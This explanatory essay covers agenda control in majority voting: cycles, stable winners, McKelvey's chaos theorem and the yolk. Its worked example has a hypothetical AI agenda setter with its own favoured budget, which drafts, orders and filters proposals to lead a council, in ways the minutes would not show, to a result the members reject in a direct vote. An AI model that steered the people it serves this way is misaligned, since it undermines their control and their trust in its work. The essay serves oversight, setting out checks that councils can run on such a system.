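# Agenda control in majority voting, and how to judge an AI that sets the agenda

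## How a majority vote depends on its agenda

Agenda control is the power to decide which proposals a group votes on, in what wording and in what order. This power matters little when there are only two options, because the group takes whichever one more members prefer. With three or more, it can matter a great deal, because majorities may prefer Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z, and then the order of the votes can settle the result. Economists and political scientists have mostly studied agenda control with committee chairs and party leaders in mind, but an AI system can now also draft a body's proposals, sort its amendments and put its ballot in order.

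The person or system that holds this power is the agenda setter. Here, "agenda setting" means control over what a body votes on, not the media-studies sense of influence over which topics the public thinks about.

### Voting on two options at a time

Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, describes a sequence of two-way votes as standard practice in committees, public meetings and parliaments, which can ask their members to vote again and again. One option in such a sequence is always the default, the policy that stands if the members vote the current proposal down. Often it is simply what the body is already doing. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, set out the usual sequence, the amendment procedure, in four steps:

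1. The body starts with a default.
2. The agenda setter puts a proposal against the default, and the members vote.
3. Whichever of the two wins becomes the default for the next round.
4. After the last round, the option still standing becomes policy.

An agenda setter with a fixed agenda must list every proposal before the first vote, while one with real-time agenda control chooses each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote. A short-sighted voter picks whichever of the two options on the ballot they prefer, without considering later votes. A look-ahead voter picks the option that leads to the final result they prefer. We assume for now that all voters are short-sighted.

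### A cycle among three options

Three council members, A, B and C, have to choose between X, Y and Z. They rank the options as follows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | X | Y | Z |
| Second choice | Z | X | Y |
| Third choice | Y | Z | X |

B and C prefer Y to X, A and C prefer Z to Y, and A and B prefer X to Z. Each option therefore loses to one of the others by two votes to one, which creates a majority cycle. The cycle occurs even though each council member ranks the options consistently, because a different pair of members forms the majority each time.

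Now let a chair decide which two options meet first, with the winner facing the option left over.

| First vote | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| X against Y: Y wins | Y against Z: Z wins | Z |
| Y against Z: Z wins | Z against X: X wins | X |
| Z against X: X wins | X against Y: Y wins | Y |

The option that enters last wins every time. A chair who wants X to win only has to hold it back until after the vote between Y and Z. On longer agendas, entering last doesn't guarantee a win, but Miller notes that entering late still generally helps because the option has fewer rivals to defeat.

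The minutes of the meeting would not reveal what the chair did, because the procedure puts only some of the possible pairs to a vote. It uses two of the three pairs when there are three options, and nine of the 45 when there are ten. Miller points out that the votes taken can never reveal that a cycle exists. Anyone who audits an agenda setter from the voting record alone will find a series of proposals that each won a fair majority. They will need the members' full rankings to learn that another order would have produced another winner.

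Cycles do not always arise. If C ranked X above Y, then X would beat both Y and Z, so it would win in any order. A proposal that no other proposal can beat by majority vote is a stable winner, usually called a Condorcet winner in the literature.

### The example council

So far, the members' rankings have been assumed. *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller 2014) presents the standard way to derive them. Each policy is a point in a space with one axis per issue. Each voter has an ideal point, the policy they like best, and in the simplest version of the model prefers whichever of two options is nearer to it.

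Suppose the council is setting its transport and parks budgets together. Each proposal is a pair of numbers, the change in transport spending followed by the change in parks spending, both in thousands, with cuts shown as negative numbers. Member A wants no change, (0,0). B wants 60 more for transport, (60,0), and C wants 60 more for parks, (0,60). The default is (20,20), so each budget rises by 20 if the council passes nothing else.

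Each member votes for the policy nearer to their ideal point. To compare two policies, it is enough to square the differences from the ideal point on each issue and add them, because the nearer policy has the smaller total. The options X, Y and Z can be the points (20,0), (40,20) and (0,40). A's totals for them are 400, 2000 and 1600, so A ranks them X, Z, Y. B's totals are 1600, 800 and 5200, and C's are 4000, 3200 and 400. These totals give the same rankings that produced the cycle.

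The council also has an AI agenda setter. It has no vote, and its favourite policy is (80,0), a large rise for transport and nothing for parks. "Favourite" means only that the system selects agendas by how close the final result comes to (80,0), whether because an operator told it to or because of its training. (80,0) fails in a direct vote against the default.

| Member | Squared distance to (80,0) | Squared distance to the default (20,20) | Vote |
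|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6400 | 800 | default |
| B | 400 | 2000 | (80,0) |
| C | 10000 | 2000 | default |

The AI loses by two votes to one. All three members would rather have (60,0) than its favourite policy, (80,0). Even B, who favours transport, wants only 60 for it.

Because of the cycle, the AI may sometimes be able to win anyway. Z, the policy (0,40), also loses to the default in a direct vote, since A and B both lie nearer to (20,20). But if the AI proposes X first, X passes because A and B prefer it to the default. The AI then proposes Y, which B and C prefer to X, and finally Z, which A and C prefer to Y. After three majority votes, the council has a policy that it would have rejected at the start. A sequence like this, in which each proposal beats the one before it, is called a majority path.

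At the last step, the AI could propose a policy worse than Z, such as (−10,40), which is Z with a cut of 10 to transport. All three members prefer Z to (−10,40), but A and C prefer (−10,40) to Y, so it would pass. A unanimous preference for one policy over another protects the council only if the preferred policy is on the ballot at the right moment.

These results depend on conditions that a real council may not meet. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) lists several, including that the agenda setter knows every voter's preferences and that voters act on differences they barely notice. In the vote on (−10,40), A chooses a policy at distance 41.2 over one at distance 44.7. If A wanted a larger gain before agreeing to a change, the path would end at Y.

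The place of the default in the order matters even more. In the paths above, the default enters first and is eliminated once the council votes it down. Feld and colleagues observe that parliamentary procedure in the English-speaking world normally brings the default in last, so members settle the amendments and then vote on the result against doing nothing. Under that rule, Z would win the early rounds but lose to (20,20) in the final vote. Whatever the AI had arranged beforehand, (80,0) would also lose to (20,20), by the same two-to-one margin as in the direct vote. An agenda setter under that rule can replace the default only with a policy that beats it in a direct vote. The council's standing orders may therefore matter as much as anything about the model when judging an AI that sets the agenda.

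### Drafting, sequencing and filtering

Feld and colleagues define agenda control as one agent's power to choose both the options and the order of the votes, with the default always among the options. For an AI, it helps to divide this power further, because a council can delegate one part and keep the rest. Grofman, in *Some Notes on Voting Schemes and the Will of the Majority*, separates adding or deleting options from changing their order. (He also discusses members who vote against their own preferences, which an AI without a vote cannot do.) Adding and deleting options are different jobs in practice, so the power divides into drafting proposals, filtering them and sequencing them.

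An AI that drafts proposals chooses their content and wording, and that choice can decide which members get their way even when there is only one vote. Against the default of (20,20), the proposal (25,5) passes with the votes of A and B, (5,25) passes with A and C, and (35,35) passes with B and C. Since each has majority support, a drafter who offers just one of them can truthfully say that the council wanted it. Language models already do this kind of work in experiments. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a model drafts candidate statements on bills for simulated lawmakers, whose positions stay fixed while the drafts change from round to round.

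Sequencing means putting existing proposals in order. If the list includes a stable winner, the order matters little, at least with short-sighted voters. In a cycle, the order can decide which proposal wins, as the chair's three orders show. Parliaments have begun to consider AI for sequencing. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Automatic sequencing of the voting order on amendments* (2024) describes a scenario from the Italian Senate in which software calculates the voting order from predefined rules and staff can adjust it.

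A filter determines which submitted proposals reach a vote. Political scientists call this gatekeeping, or negative agenda control. Suppose C submits (5,25), which A and C together would pass. If the AI holds it back, the default stands, and the minutes contain no vote for anyone to question. A step meant for convenience can also filter proposals. Bonomi, Lupo and Piccirilli (2025), in *Logical and procedural rules for parliamentary amendments*, suggest that generative AI could group identical or similar amendments. If the council then votes on only one amendment from each group, whoever drew up the groups has filtered out the rest.

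The AI on the example council needs to both draft and sequence proposals to have a path to (80,0). If it only sequences, it can only arrange what others submit, and no member has a reason to submit (80,0). If it only drafts, it can write (80,0) but cannot choose which votes come first, so the proposal may well face the default directly and lose. If it only filters, it can keep the default or let someone else's proposal through, but neither leads to (80,0).

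### From Condorcet to Riker

The French mathematician Condorcet described majority cycles in 1785. According to McLean (2019), in *Voting*, his work was then lost for almost a century, until the Oxford mathematician Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, came upon the same problem while thinking about college elections. In 1873 Dodgson proved that the result of a knockout vote can depend on which pair of candidates meets first, a conclusion he thought "preposterous", and in 1876 he gave the cycle its name. His work was also neglected until the economist Duncan Black rediscovered it in the twentieth century. Black founded the modern theory of committees, and in 1948 he proved that when all options lie on a single line, the middle voter's ideal point beats every other option. Kenneth Arrow's *Social Choice and Individual Values* overshadowed Black's contributions from 1951, and *Duncan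 Black and group decision-making* (Igersheim, 2025) describes the bitter dispute over who came first.

Black's result requires the options to lie on a single line. In 1967 Charles Plott worked out how special the arrangement of voters' ideal points must be for a stable winner to exist when there are two or more issues. Richard McKelvey went further in 1976, and his *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) proved that a series of majority votes can generally lead from almost any policy to almost any other. Norman Schofield's 1978 theorem, which many writers conflate with McKelvey's, concerns continuous paths of such votes, which cannot jump across the policy space. William Riker, an American political scientist who had helped Black win recognition, studied what these results meant for politics. As early as 1961, in a passage quoted in *An Intellectual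 Odyssey*, he suggested that legislative strategy might prove to be "a science with quite coherent rules". He later coined the word "heresthetics" for the practice of winning by restructuring the choice, without persuading anyone to change their preferences.

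## Find out whether any proposal beats all the others

If the list of proposals includes a stable winner, it wins in any order, so an AI that only sets the order cannot stop it. An AI that also chooses which proposals get a vote can leave the stable winner out, and if the remaining proposals form a cycle, the order matters again. Anyone who delegates an agenda should therefore check whether a stable winner exists and whether it will reach a vote.

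### One issue

Suppose a council of five has only the transport budget to settle, and its members want changes of 0, 10, 30, 40 and 60. Suppose also that their preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each member prefers the nearer of any two options on the same side of their favourite. Then, by Black's result, the median member's favourite, 30, beats every other option. Against 35, for instance, it gets the votes of the members at 0, 10 and 30, because 30 lies between the first two members and 35. The same argument works for options below 30. The result holds wherever the five members' favourites lie, and Saari (1997), in *The generic existence of a core for q-rules*, contrasts this robustness with the fragile results for several issues.

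With an even number of members, no proposal can beat either of the two middle positions or any figure between them. If the member at 60 leaves, for example, no proposal can beat any figure from 10 to 30. For ranked options, *Map of Elections* (2024) likewise reports that single-peaked rankings always produce a majority winner when the number of voters is odd, and at least one unbeaten option when it is even.

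Miller shows that if members judge options only by distance from their own preferred option, a body with an odd number of members always prefers whichever option is closer to the median. Cycles are then impossible, even among the losing options. An AI that dislikes 30 could keep it off the ballot, but no series of votes could move the budget further from 30 than it already was.

A decision about one quantity can still fail the single-peaked test. Say the council can build no swimming pool, a small one or a large one. One member wants no pool, then the small one, then the large one. Another wants the small pool, then the large one, then none. The last member wants the large pool, then none, then the small one, which seems to that member a waste of money. This one all-or-nothing view is enough to create a cycle, in which majorities prefer no pool to the small one, the small one to the large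 one, and the large one to no pool.

### Two or more issues

With the parks budget included again, five members have ideal points at (30,30), (0,0), (60,60), (0,60) and (60,0). Here (30,30) is a stable winner. The members at (0,0) and (60,60) lie in opposite directions from it, so a proposal that one of them prefers to (30,30) is worse for the other. The same is true of the members at (0,60) and (60,0). A challenger can therefore win at most one vote from each pair and can't win over the member at (30,30), so it gets at most two of the five votes.

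Under Plott's 1967 condition, a policy is stable among an odd number of members if one member's ideal point is at that policy and the others can be paired so that each pair's ideal points lie on a straight line through the policy, on opposite sides of it. Miller adds that when no two members share an ideal point, a policy is stable only if it meets this condition.

The condition is easy to break. Suppose the member at (60,60) comes to want slightly less for parks and moves to (60,50), and the members then vote between (30,30) and (32.5,27).

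| Member | Squared distance to (30,30) | Squared distance to (32.5,27) | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| (30,30) | 0 | 15.25 | (30,30) |
| (0,0) | 1800 | 1785.25 | (32.5,27) |
| (60,50) | 1300 | 1285.25 | (32.5,27) |
| (0,60) | 1800 | 2145.25 | (30,30) |
| (60,0) | 1800 | 1485.25 | (32.5,27) |

The former winner loses by three votes to two, and no other policy now beats all the rest. A median line has no more than half the members on either side. If a policy lies off a median line, the nearest point on the line beats it, because the members on the line and beyond it form a majority and are all closer to that point. A stable winner must therefore lie on every median line, and for an odd number of members Miller shows that it must also be some member's ideal point. After the move, the line through (0,0) and (60,50) is a median line, and so is the line through (0,60), (30,30) and (60,0). No member's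 ideal point is on both lines, so there is no stable winner.

Grofman and Feld (1992) show in *Group Decision Making over Multidimensional Objects of Choice* that a policy can lose only to proposals within twice its distance from the furthest median line. For (30,30) that distance is 3.8, so a single vote can move policy only a short distance, at most 7.7. This doesn't settle how far an agenda setter could move policy along a long majority path.

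The example council of A, B and C has no stable winner either, because each side of the triangle formed by their ideal points is a median line and the three sides have no point in common. A council with three members and two issues has a stable winner only when all three ideal points lie on one straight line.

### How many issues it takes

A stable winner is of little use if it disappears when one member's preferences shift slightly. Theorists have therefore asked how many issues it takes before no stable winner can survive small changes in members' preferences. The answer depends on the number of members, n, and the number of votes needed to pass a proposal, q. McKelvey and Schofield's *Structural Instability of the Core* puts it at no more than 2q − n + 1. With that many issues or more, almost every set of preferences lacks a stable winner. Under simple majority rule, 2q − n + 1 is two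 when n is odd and three when n is even.

Banks (1995), in *Singularity theory and core existence in the spatial model*, then showed that Schofield's and McKelvey's proofs were incorrect and worked out the thresholds that their method does support. Saari established the exact thresholds two years later. They match the old ones for simple majority rule, where a robust stable winner can exist on one issue when n is odd and on up to two when n is even. The correction matters when a large majority is required. If a proposal needs 30 votes out of 35, the old formula rules out stability with 26 issues, but Saari found robust unbeaten policies with exactly 26. If members judge proposals by distance alone, his limit is 25, which agrees with the old formula.

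Saari's result is a poor reason for a council to choose an even number of members unless it is very small, because the result shows only that robust examples exist, and they may be rare. *The Probability of Majority Rule Instability in the 2D Euclidean Model* (Tovey, 2010) shows that with two issues and two or four members, there is always an unbeaten policy. For larger bodies with 2m members, whose ideal points are drawn independently at random, the chance of an unbeaten policy is at most about 2 × m!/mᵐ. That bound is 44% for six members, 19% for eight, 3% for twelve and less than 0.1% for twenty. The chance falls because a member's ideal point is unbeaten only if a line rotating about it meets the other members' ideal points at alternating ends, and random positions rarely produce that pattern.

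### Larger majorities

Requiring more votes to replace a policy leaves more policies unbeaten. Greenberg (1979) proved in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives* that with m issues, an unbeaten policy always exists if the rule requires the votes of more than m/(m+1) of the members. That is more than half on one issue, more than two-thirds on two and more than three-quarters on three. At or below the threshold, some sets of preferences have no unbeaten policy.

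In the five-member council, more than two-thirds means four votes. Even after the member moves to (60,50), no proposal can get four votes against (30,30), because the members at (0,60) and (60,0) still want to move in opposite directions from it. But in the council of A, B and C, a simple majority of two votes is exactly two-thirds, so only a unanimous vote exceeds the threshold.

Greenberg's second bound, for a fixed list of T options, is that the rule must require more than (T − 1)/T of the members. In a cycle through all T options, a member with a consistent ranking can support at most T − 1 of the T steps. If every step needs more than (T − 1)/T of the members, the cycle needs more votes than the members can cast. With three options the threshold is two-thirds again, but with ten it is nine-tenths, so the guarantee soon becomes useless if an AI can keep adding drafts.

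Greenberg's bounds cover the worst possible preferences. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) gives conditions on more ordinary preferences under which a 64% majority rule guarantees an unbeatable policy on any number of issues. That policy is the mean voter's favourite. Roughly, the conditions require a large electorate whose views thin out smoothly from a single centre, so a five-member council cannot meet them. In some large bodies, a much smaller increase over a simple majority is enough. Miller simulated 435 members voting on two issues, first with their views spread around a centre and then with the members split into two camps of nearly equal size. In both cases an unbeaten policy existed once the rule required 230 votes, 12 more than a simple majority.

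Saari illustrates this remedy with papal elections. When a bare majority of the cardinals could elect a pope, rival claimants split the Church several times, and in 1179 the Third Lateran Council adopted a two-thirds rule. To replace a pope elected by two-thirds, the cardinals who opposed him would have to persuade half of his original supporters to switch sides.

The drawback is that bad policies are safe too. Miller calls the likely result gridlock, because a body with many unbeaten policies cannot respond when its members' preferences change. If A, B and C required unanimity, no vote could remove any policy inside their triangle or on its edge. Once (60,0) was the default, A and C would be stuck with it, though both live far from it. An AI that could choose the starting default would then have little need to control the order of votes. *Special Majorities Rationalized* (Goodin and List,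 2003) considers a symmetrical version, which requires either side to reach the special majority to win. This removes the bias towards the default but often gives no verdict.

A veto also guarantees an unbeaten policy, as Grofman and Feld note. If every change needed A's consent, no proposal could replace (0,0). But this stability comes from giving one member control, which may be worse than the instability it prevents.

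### How to run the check

If members have ranked the options, you can check by counting, for each pair, how many members prefer one to the other. An option that loses none of its comparisons is a stable winner. If every option loses at least one, there is a cycle. Even after finding a winner, it is worth comparing the remaining options, because an AI could use a cycle among them to influence the result if the winner never reached the ballot.

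The margins matter as much as the result. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) examines a 2021 city council election in Minneapolis with roughly 10,000 voters. Arab beat Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight voters who ranked Worlobah just above Arab had swapped the two, Arab would have beaten everyone. A 2022 school board election in Oakland had a cycle that depended on a margin of 46 votes. Errors in a few ballots could create or remove a cycle that close, and so could an AI that guesses members' preferences instead of asking for them.

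If a body has no rankings but can estimate its members' ideal points, for instance from past votes, it can test whether all median lines pass through one member's ideal point. With two or more issues and an odd number of members, the estimated points will nearly always fail this test, because a shift as small as the one from (60,60) to (60,50) is enough to break the condition. A failure is therefore weak evidence of trouble, and measuring how far the median lines are from meeting is more useful.

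Both tests collect the information that an agenda setter needs to exploit a cycle. To avoid this risk, a body should have someone other than the AI agenda setter hold the rankings and run the count.

### How often cycles turn up

Cycles are rare in public elections. Todd and Volić found a majority winner in 536 of 538 ranked-choice elections from the United States (28 of them for officers of the American Psychological Association), 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections and all 328 Australian elections. In total, 16 of the 1,936 elections, fewer than one in a hundred, had no majority winner. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), Gehrlein and Lepelley reviewed 37 empirical studies published between 1955 and 2009 and concluded that the paradox "probably is not a widespread phenomenon".

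Small groups with many options are less likely to have a majority winner. Todd and Volić also looked at 22,309 polls from a free online voting service, and only 74% had one. The polls with a majority winner averaged 9 options and 33 ballots. Some of the others may have been ties, which are common in small groups, so at most 26% had no unbeaten option. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* cites simulations with 15 voters whose preferences follow a spatial model. A majority winner existed 98% of the time with three options and 59% of the time with fifty.

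How often one option beats all the others also depends on where the rankings come from. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (Boehmer and Schaar, 2022) draws elections with 15 candidates and 30 voters from data that mostly come from sports results, music charts and statistical indicators. Of these elections, 86% had a strict majority winner, and in another 8% the best option was only tied. But when the "voters" were indicators of quality of life and the "candidates" were cities, 37% had a strict majority winner. An AI that ranks options on a dozen criteria and counts each criterion as a voter is closer to the case of the cities than to an election.

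None of these figures measures the risk from an agenda setter who is looking for a cycle. The candidates in a Scottish ward were not chosen to produce one, but an AI that drafts proposals can search the whole space of policies for options that do. The low rates are therefore reassuring if the members drew up the list themselves, but much less so if the AI wrote it.

### Dividing a fixed sum

When three or more members divide a fixed sum by majority vote and each cares only about their own share, every division loses to some other division. At least one member must receive something, and a proposal that takes that member's share and splits it among all the others wins every vote but that member's.

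Suppose A, B and C have 60 thousand to share. The division (30,30,0) loses to (40,0,20), because A and C both gain. That division loses to (0,20,40), which is better for B and C. And (0,20,40) loses to (30,30,0), which is better for A and B, so the council is back at the first division.

Requiring a larger majority hardly helps. With n members, some new proposal can always make all but one of them better off, so only a unanimity rule stops the process. Greenberg's bound gives the same answer. A division among n members has n − 1 independent amounts, so the rule must require more than n − 1 of the n votes. The 64% rule does not apply, because each member would most like to take everything, which puts the ideal points at the extreme corners of the space. A stable result requires members to care about something besides their own share. For example, an equal split could hold if enough of them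 would vote against any unequal division on principle. If members care only about their own shares, the result depends on who may propose, and when.

### Decisions that call for caution

An AI that sets the agenda poses the least risk when members choose a point on a single scale, such as a tax rate, a speed limit or an opening hour, and few of them have all-or-nothing views. The risk is also fairly low when a large electorate chooses from a short list that did not come from the AI.

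Budgets with several headings, planning packages and policy platforms are more exposed to agenda control, because the AI can combine their parts in any proportion. Decisions that divide a fixed total are the most exposed, whether a council is sharing out money, staff posts, night shifts or the sites of waste depots.

A language model can write fifty versions of a motion almost as easily as three, and a small committee is much less likely to have a majority winner among fifty. The check should therefore be repeated whenever the AI adds an option, especially one that brings in a second issue. If the council is voting on transport alone, no other position can beat the median one. Once the AI attaches a parks clause, A, B and C are back in a triangle with no stable winner.

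## Work out how far a sequence of votes can move the result

Since A, B and C have no stable winner, two of them would accept some other proposal whatever the current policy is. An agenda setter can put one such proposal after another to a vote. How far policy can move this way depends on where the members' ideal points lie, how many votes the agenda setter can call, and how much each proposal may change policy.

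### McKelvey's theorem

In 1967 the economist Gordon Tullock argued that majority cycles would generally stay within a small part of the policy space and were therefore little cause for concern. According to Law & Liberty's *Federalist 10 and the Chaos Theorem, Part I*, his article prompted McKelvey to study the question and reach the opposite conclusion in 1976.

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, made four assumptions:

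- Policies differ on two or more issues.
- Each voter prefers whichever of two policies is nearer to their ideal point.
- Voters are short-sighted.
- There is no stable winner.

Under these conditions, a sequence of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other. An agenda setter who knows every voter's ideal point and can keep calling votes can therefore move the body to any policy, even one that every voter ranks below the starting policy. As the previous section showed, the last assumption nearly always holds when an odd number of members decide two issues.

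Real members may not judge policies by distance. In 1979 McKelvey assumed only that small changes in policy make small differences to how much a member likes it, and that no two members have the same preferences throughout any region, however small. Under these conditions, a majority path still joins almost any two policies. The result also holds for every voting rule under which exactly one camp can win whenever the members split into two. Weighted voting without ties is an example, so giving some members more votes than others does not prevent such paths unless one member can win alone.

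Schofield (1978), in *Instability of Simple Dynamic Games*, studied paths that move continuously. Suppose the AI could change the council's budget only by tiny amounts. From a policy inside the triangle, B and C would both support moving towards the line that joins their ideal points. Once policy reached that line, any further small step would leave at least one of them worse off, so they would no longer agree. Miller explains that with two issues this keeps a continuous path more or less within the set of policies that no other policy beats unanimously, which for the council is the triangle. McKelvey's paths can leave the triangle because each proposal may jump over such a line.

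### The reflection construction

The default, (20,20), lies on A's side of the line through B's and C's ideal points. Its mirror image across that line is (40,40). Every point on the line is equally far from these two policies, so B and C would be indifferent between them. If the AI instead proposes (38,38), which is slightly closer to the line, B and C both prefer it to the default and outvote A.

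The line through A and B is the horizontal axis, and the mirror image of (38,38) across it is (38,−38). The AI again moves slightly closer to the line and proposes (38,−36), which A and B prefer to (38,38). It can then propose its favourite policy directly. The table gives each member's squared distance to each policy.

| Policy | A | B | C | Passes with the votes of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (20,20) | 800 | 2000 | 2000 | (default) |
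| (38,38) | 2888 | 1928 | 1928 | B and C |
| (38,−36) | 2740 | 1780 | 10660 | A and B |
| (80,0) | 6400 | 400 | 10000 | B and C |

After three votes, the AI gets its favourite policy, which the council would have rejected in a direct vote. The last vote depends on C, who wants 60 more for parks. C votes for a budget that gives parks nothing extra because the alternative is a parks cut of 36, which the AI proposed one vote earlier.

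Two votes would not have been enough to reach (80,0). Any policy that beats (20,20) lies within 57 of A and within 83 of C, while (80,0) is 80 from A and 100 from C. Both would therefore vote against (80,0) in the second round, whatever the AI had proposed in the first.

The same construction can lead the council to an outcome that no member wants. Starting from (38,−36), the AI reflects the point across the line through A and C, then across the line through B and C.

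| Policy | A | B | C | Passes with the votes of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (38,−36) | 2740 | 1780 | 10660 | A and B |
| (−36,−36) | 2592 | 10512 | 10512 | A and C |
| (94,94) | 17672 | 9992 | 9992 | B and C |

Nobody on the council wants more than 60 extra for either budget, but both have now gone up by 94. All three members are much further from (94,94) than from (20,20), where their totals were 800, 2000 and 2000. Yet B and C each voted with the majority in three of the four votes, and A did so in two. An AI that an operator had told to maximise total spending would have a reason to stop at (94,94), but an AI whose favourite was (80,0) would not.

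In a larger body, a median line replaces the line through two members. The majority on or beyond it prefers a policy just short of the current policy's mirror image. *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting* gives an example with five voters, three of whom vote to replace a policy that no alternative would beat unanimously.

### Searching a list of proposals

A computer can find majority paths without any geometry. For each pair of policies on a list, it draws an arrow from the loser to the winner. A majority path is any route that follows the arrows. To find the shortest path from the default to a target, the computer marks every policy that beats the default, then every unmarked policy that beats one of those, and so on until it marks the target. The number of rounds is the number of votes the agenda setter needs.

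For the four policies on the AI's path, the arrows lead from (20,20) to (38,38), then to (38,−36), then to (80,0). The other three arrows point backwards, since (38,−36) and (80,0) both lose to (20,20), and (80,0) also loses to (38,38). If the AI could choose only the order of these four, with the default (20,20) first, it would have six options. One ends at (80,0), two end at (38,−36) and three end at (38,38), so none ends at the default.

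An AI that drafts proposals can make its own list of policies. A grid of every even number from −100 to 100 for each budget has 10,201 policies and includes the whole path above. An ordinary laptop can search it in seconds. Anyone who knows the members' preferences can run the same search to find out what an AI agenda setter could achieve in three votes or ten.

A different test applies if the AI must put every option on the list to a vote and controls only the order. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2015) turns an earlier result of Miller's into a fast algorithm for an odd number of voters. The algorithm sorts the options into groups within which the arrows lead from any option to any other. The groups form a ranking, because every option in a higher group beats every option in a lower one. An option can win under some order if and only if it is in the top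 group. To make it win, the agenda setter finds a loop of arrows that passes once through every option in that group and enters those options in the order of the loop, with the chosen option last. The remaining options can go anywhere, because they lose to everything in the top group.

Bredereck and colleagues found that an agenda setter could rarely change the winner in real voting data. This fits the low rates of cycles in public elections, and both findings have the same weakness when used as evidence about an AI that writes the list.

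Their paper also shows that the protection a stable winner gives depends on the procedure. Many European parliaments, including those of Germany, France and Norway, use the successive procedure. Members vote on the first option by itself, and it wins only if a majority prefers it to everything still to come. Otherwise they drop it and turn to the next. Suppose three members rank three options, the first as a, b, c, the second as b, a, c, and the third as c, a, b. Option a beats both others in direct votes. But if it comes up first, only one member prefers it to everything else, so it fails, and b then beats c. Under this procedure, a stable winner is sure to win only if it comes in one of the last two places on the agenda.

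### The yolk

A majority path may exist but be too long to use. The best measure of its length is the yolk. *On the Approximability of the Yolk in the Spatial Model of Voting* (Hu and Bailey, 2024) defines the yolk as the smallest ball that touches every median hyperplane. With two issues, this is the smallest circle that touches every median line. If there is a stable winner, all the median lines meet at that point and the yolk has a radius of zero. The further the lines are from meeting at one point, the larger the circle.

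*Computing the Yolk in Spatial Voting Games without Computing Median Lines* (Gudmundsson and Wong, 2019) gives a simple way to test whether a circle touches every median line. The test rolls a straight line around the circle's edge and counts the members on the side away from the circle. If the count never reaches half the members, the circle touches every median line. The yolk is the smallest such circle.

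For the council, the yolk is the largest circle that fits inside the triangle. Its centre is at about (17.6, 17.6) and its radius is about 17.6. It covers more than half of the triangle, and the default lies inside it.

Miller sets out a short proof of McKelvey's theorem for two issues, using the yolk. The proof relies on a limit to how far out one vote can go. If y beats x, then y is at most two yolk radii further from the yolk's centre than x is. Let x be at distance d from the centre. The median line perpendicular to the line from x through the centre must touch the yolk, so it is at most d plus one radius from x. A point that beats x in this direction must be nearer to x than x's mirror image in that median line. The mirror image is at most twice as far from x as the median line can be, which puts it at most d plus two radii beyond the centre. In other directions the limit is tighter.

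The path then has two stages:

1. The agenda setter moves policy outwards. Three of the median lines touch the yolk only at its edge and form a triangle around it. Wherever the current policy is, at least one of these lines has the policy and the yolk's centre on the same side and is at least one radius from the policy. Reflecting across that line adds at least four times the squared radius to the policy's squared distance from the centre. Stepping back slightly costs as little as the agenda setter likes, so policy can go as far out as necessary.
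2. Once policy is more than two radii further out than the target, the target wins a direct vote.

In the council, (94,94) is about 108 from the centre and (80,0) is about 65. These distances differ by more than two radii, and (80,0) beats (94,94) with the votes of A and B, as the proof requires.

The limit on each vote also sets a minimum number of votes for any path. The default is 3.4 from the centre and (80,0) is 64.8 from it, so the AI has to move policy 61.4 further from the centre. One vote can add at most 35.1 to that distance, so the AI needs at least two votes. If the yolk's radius were 2 and the distances were the same, one vote could add at most 4, and the AI would need at least 16 votes.

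A yolk radius of 2 is realistic. When one member of the five-member council in the previous section moved from (60,60) to (60,50), the council lost its stable winner and its yolk had a radius of about 1.9. McKelvey's theorem applies to that council just as it does to A, B and C, but moving policy outwards takes many more votes there.

The minimum is often too low for small groups. The council, for example, needs three votes rather than two. Feld and colleagues found the same gap for three members at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The minimum depends only on the yolk's size and position, but the members' ideal points may rule out the shortest paths.

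### Large bodies, party blocs and estimation errors

Hu and Bailey report that in Tovey's random model, the yolk's radius shrinks towards zero as the number of voters grows. A large assembly of independent members should therefore be much harder to steer than a committee of three. But if 300 members belong to three equal parties that always vote as blocs, with the ideal points of A, B and C, the yolk is exactly as large as the council's, and the AI can use the same three proposals.

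McKelvey's original method for computing the yolk, a common shortcut, checks only the median lines that pass through two or more ideal points. Later work showed that this can make the yolk look too small. Hu and Bailey give an example with six members, four near the corners of a long, thin rectangle and two on its central axis. The yolk's true radius is 1, but the shortcut gives almost zero, which would make the body look nearly immune to agenda control.

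For an odd number of members and two issues, Hu and Bailey prove that the true radius is at most twice the shortcut's figure, so doubling that figure gives a safe upper bound. No such correction exists for an even number of members, or for three or more issues. Even where doubling works, the shortcut can misplace the centre by many radii, which would distort every distance measured from it. Exact methods run quickly for a small committee, so it has little reason to use the shortcut.

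### Why plausible agendas may end near the centre

Feld and colleagues argue that although McKelvey's paths exist, an agenda somebody could plausibly run will probably end in the central part of the space. They begin with the difference between moving inwards and moving outwards. If the default is more than two yolk radii from the centre, one vote can bring policy to the centre. Two votes can reach any policy closer to the centre than the default, however small the yolk.

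The AI needs three votes to move the council from (20,20) to (80,0), but the council can go back in one, because A and C prefer (20,20). The AI must therefore also control when the voting stops. If any member can propose another motion, the (80,0) budget stands only until someone proposes the old one.

A fast path outwards also looks odd, because it swings back and forth across the space in growing jumps. This happens because the policies that beat the current one and lie much further out tend to be on the opposite side of the yolk. On the way to (80,0), the change in the council's parks budget goes from 20 to 38, then to −36, then to 0. Members might notice these swings even if they would never notice a cycle in their preferences.

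Limiting the size of each change would stop these swings. Feld and colleagues consider a case where no proposal can be more than six yolk radii from the current policy. If the current policy is two radii from the centre, the limit doesn't affect how far out the next vote can move it. At ten radii, the limit cuts the possible outward movement to less than a third of what it would otherwise be, and at 30 radii to a tenth. These figures follow from a general rule that a winning proposal at distance s from the current policy adds at most 2 × r × s to the squared distance from the centre, where r is the yolk's radius.

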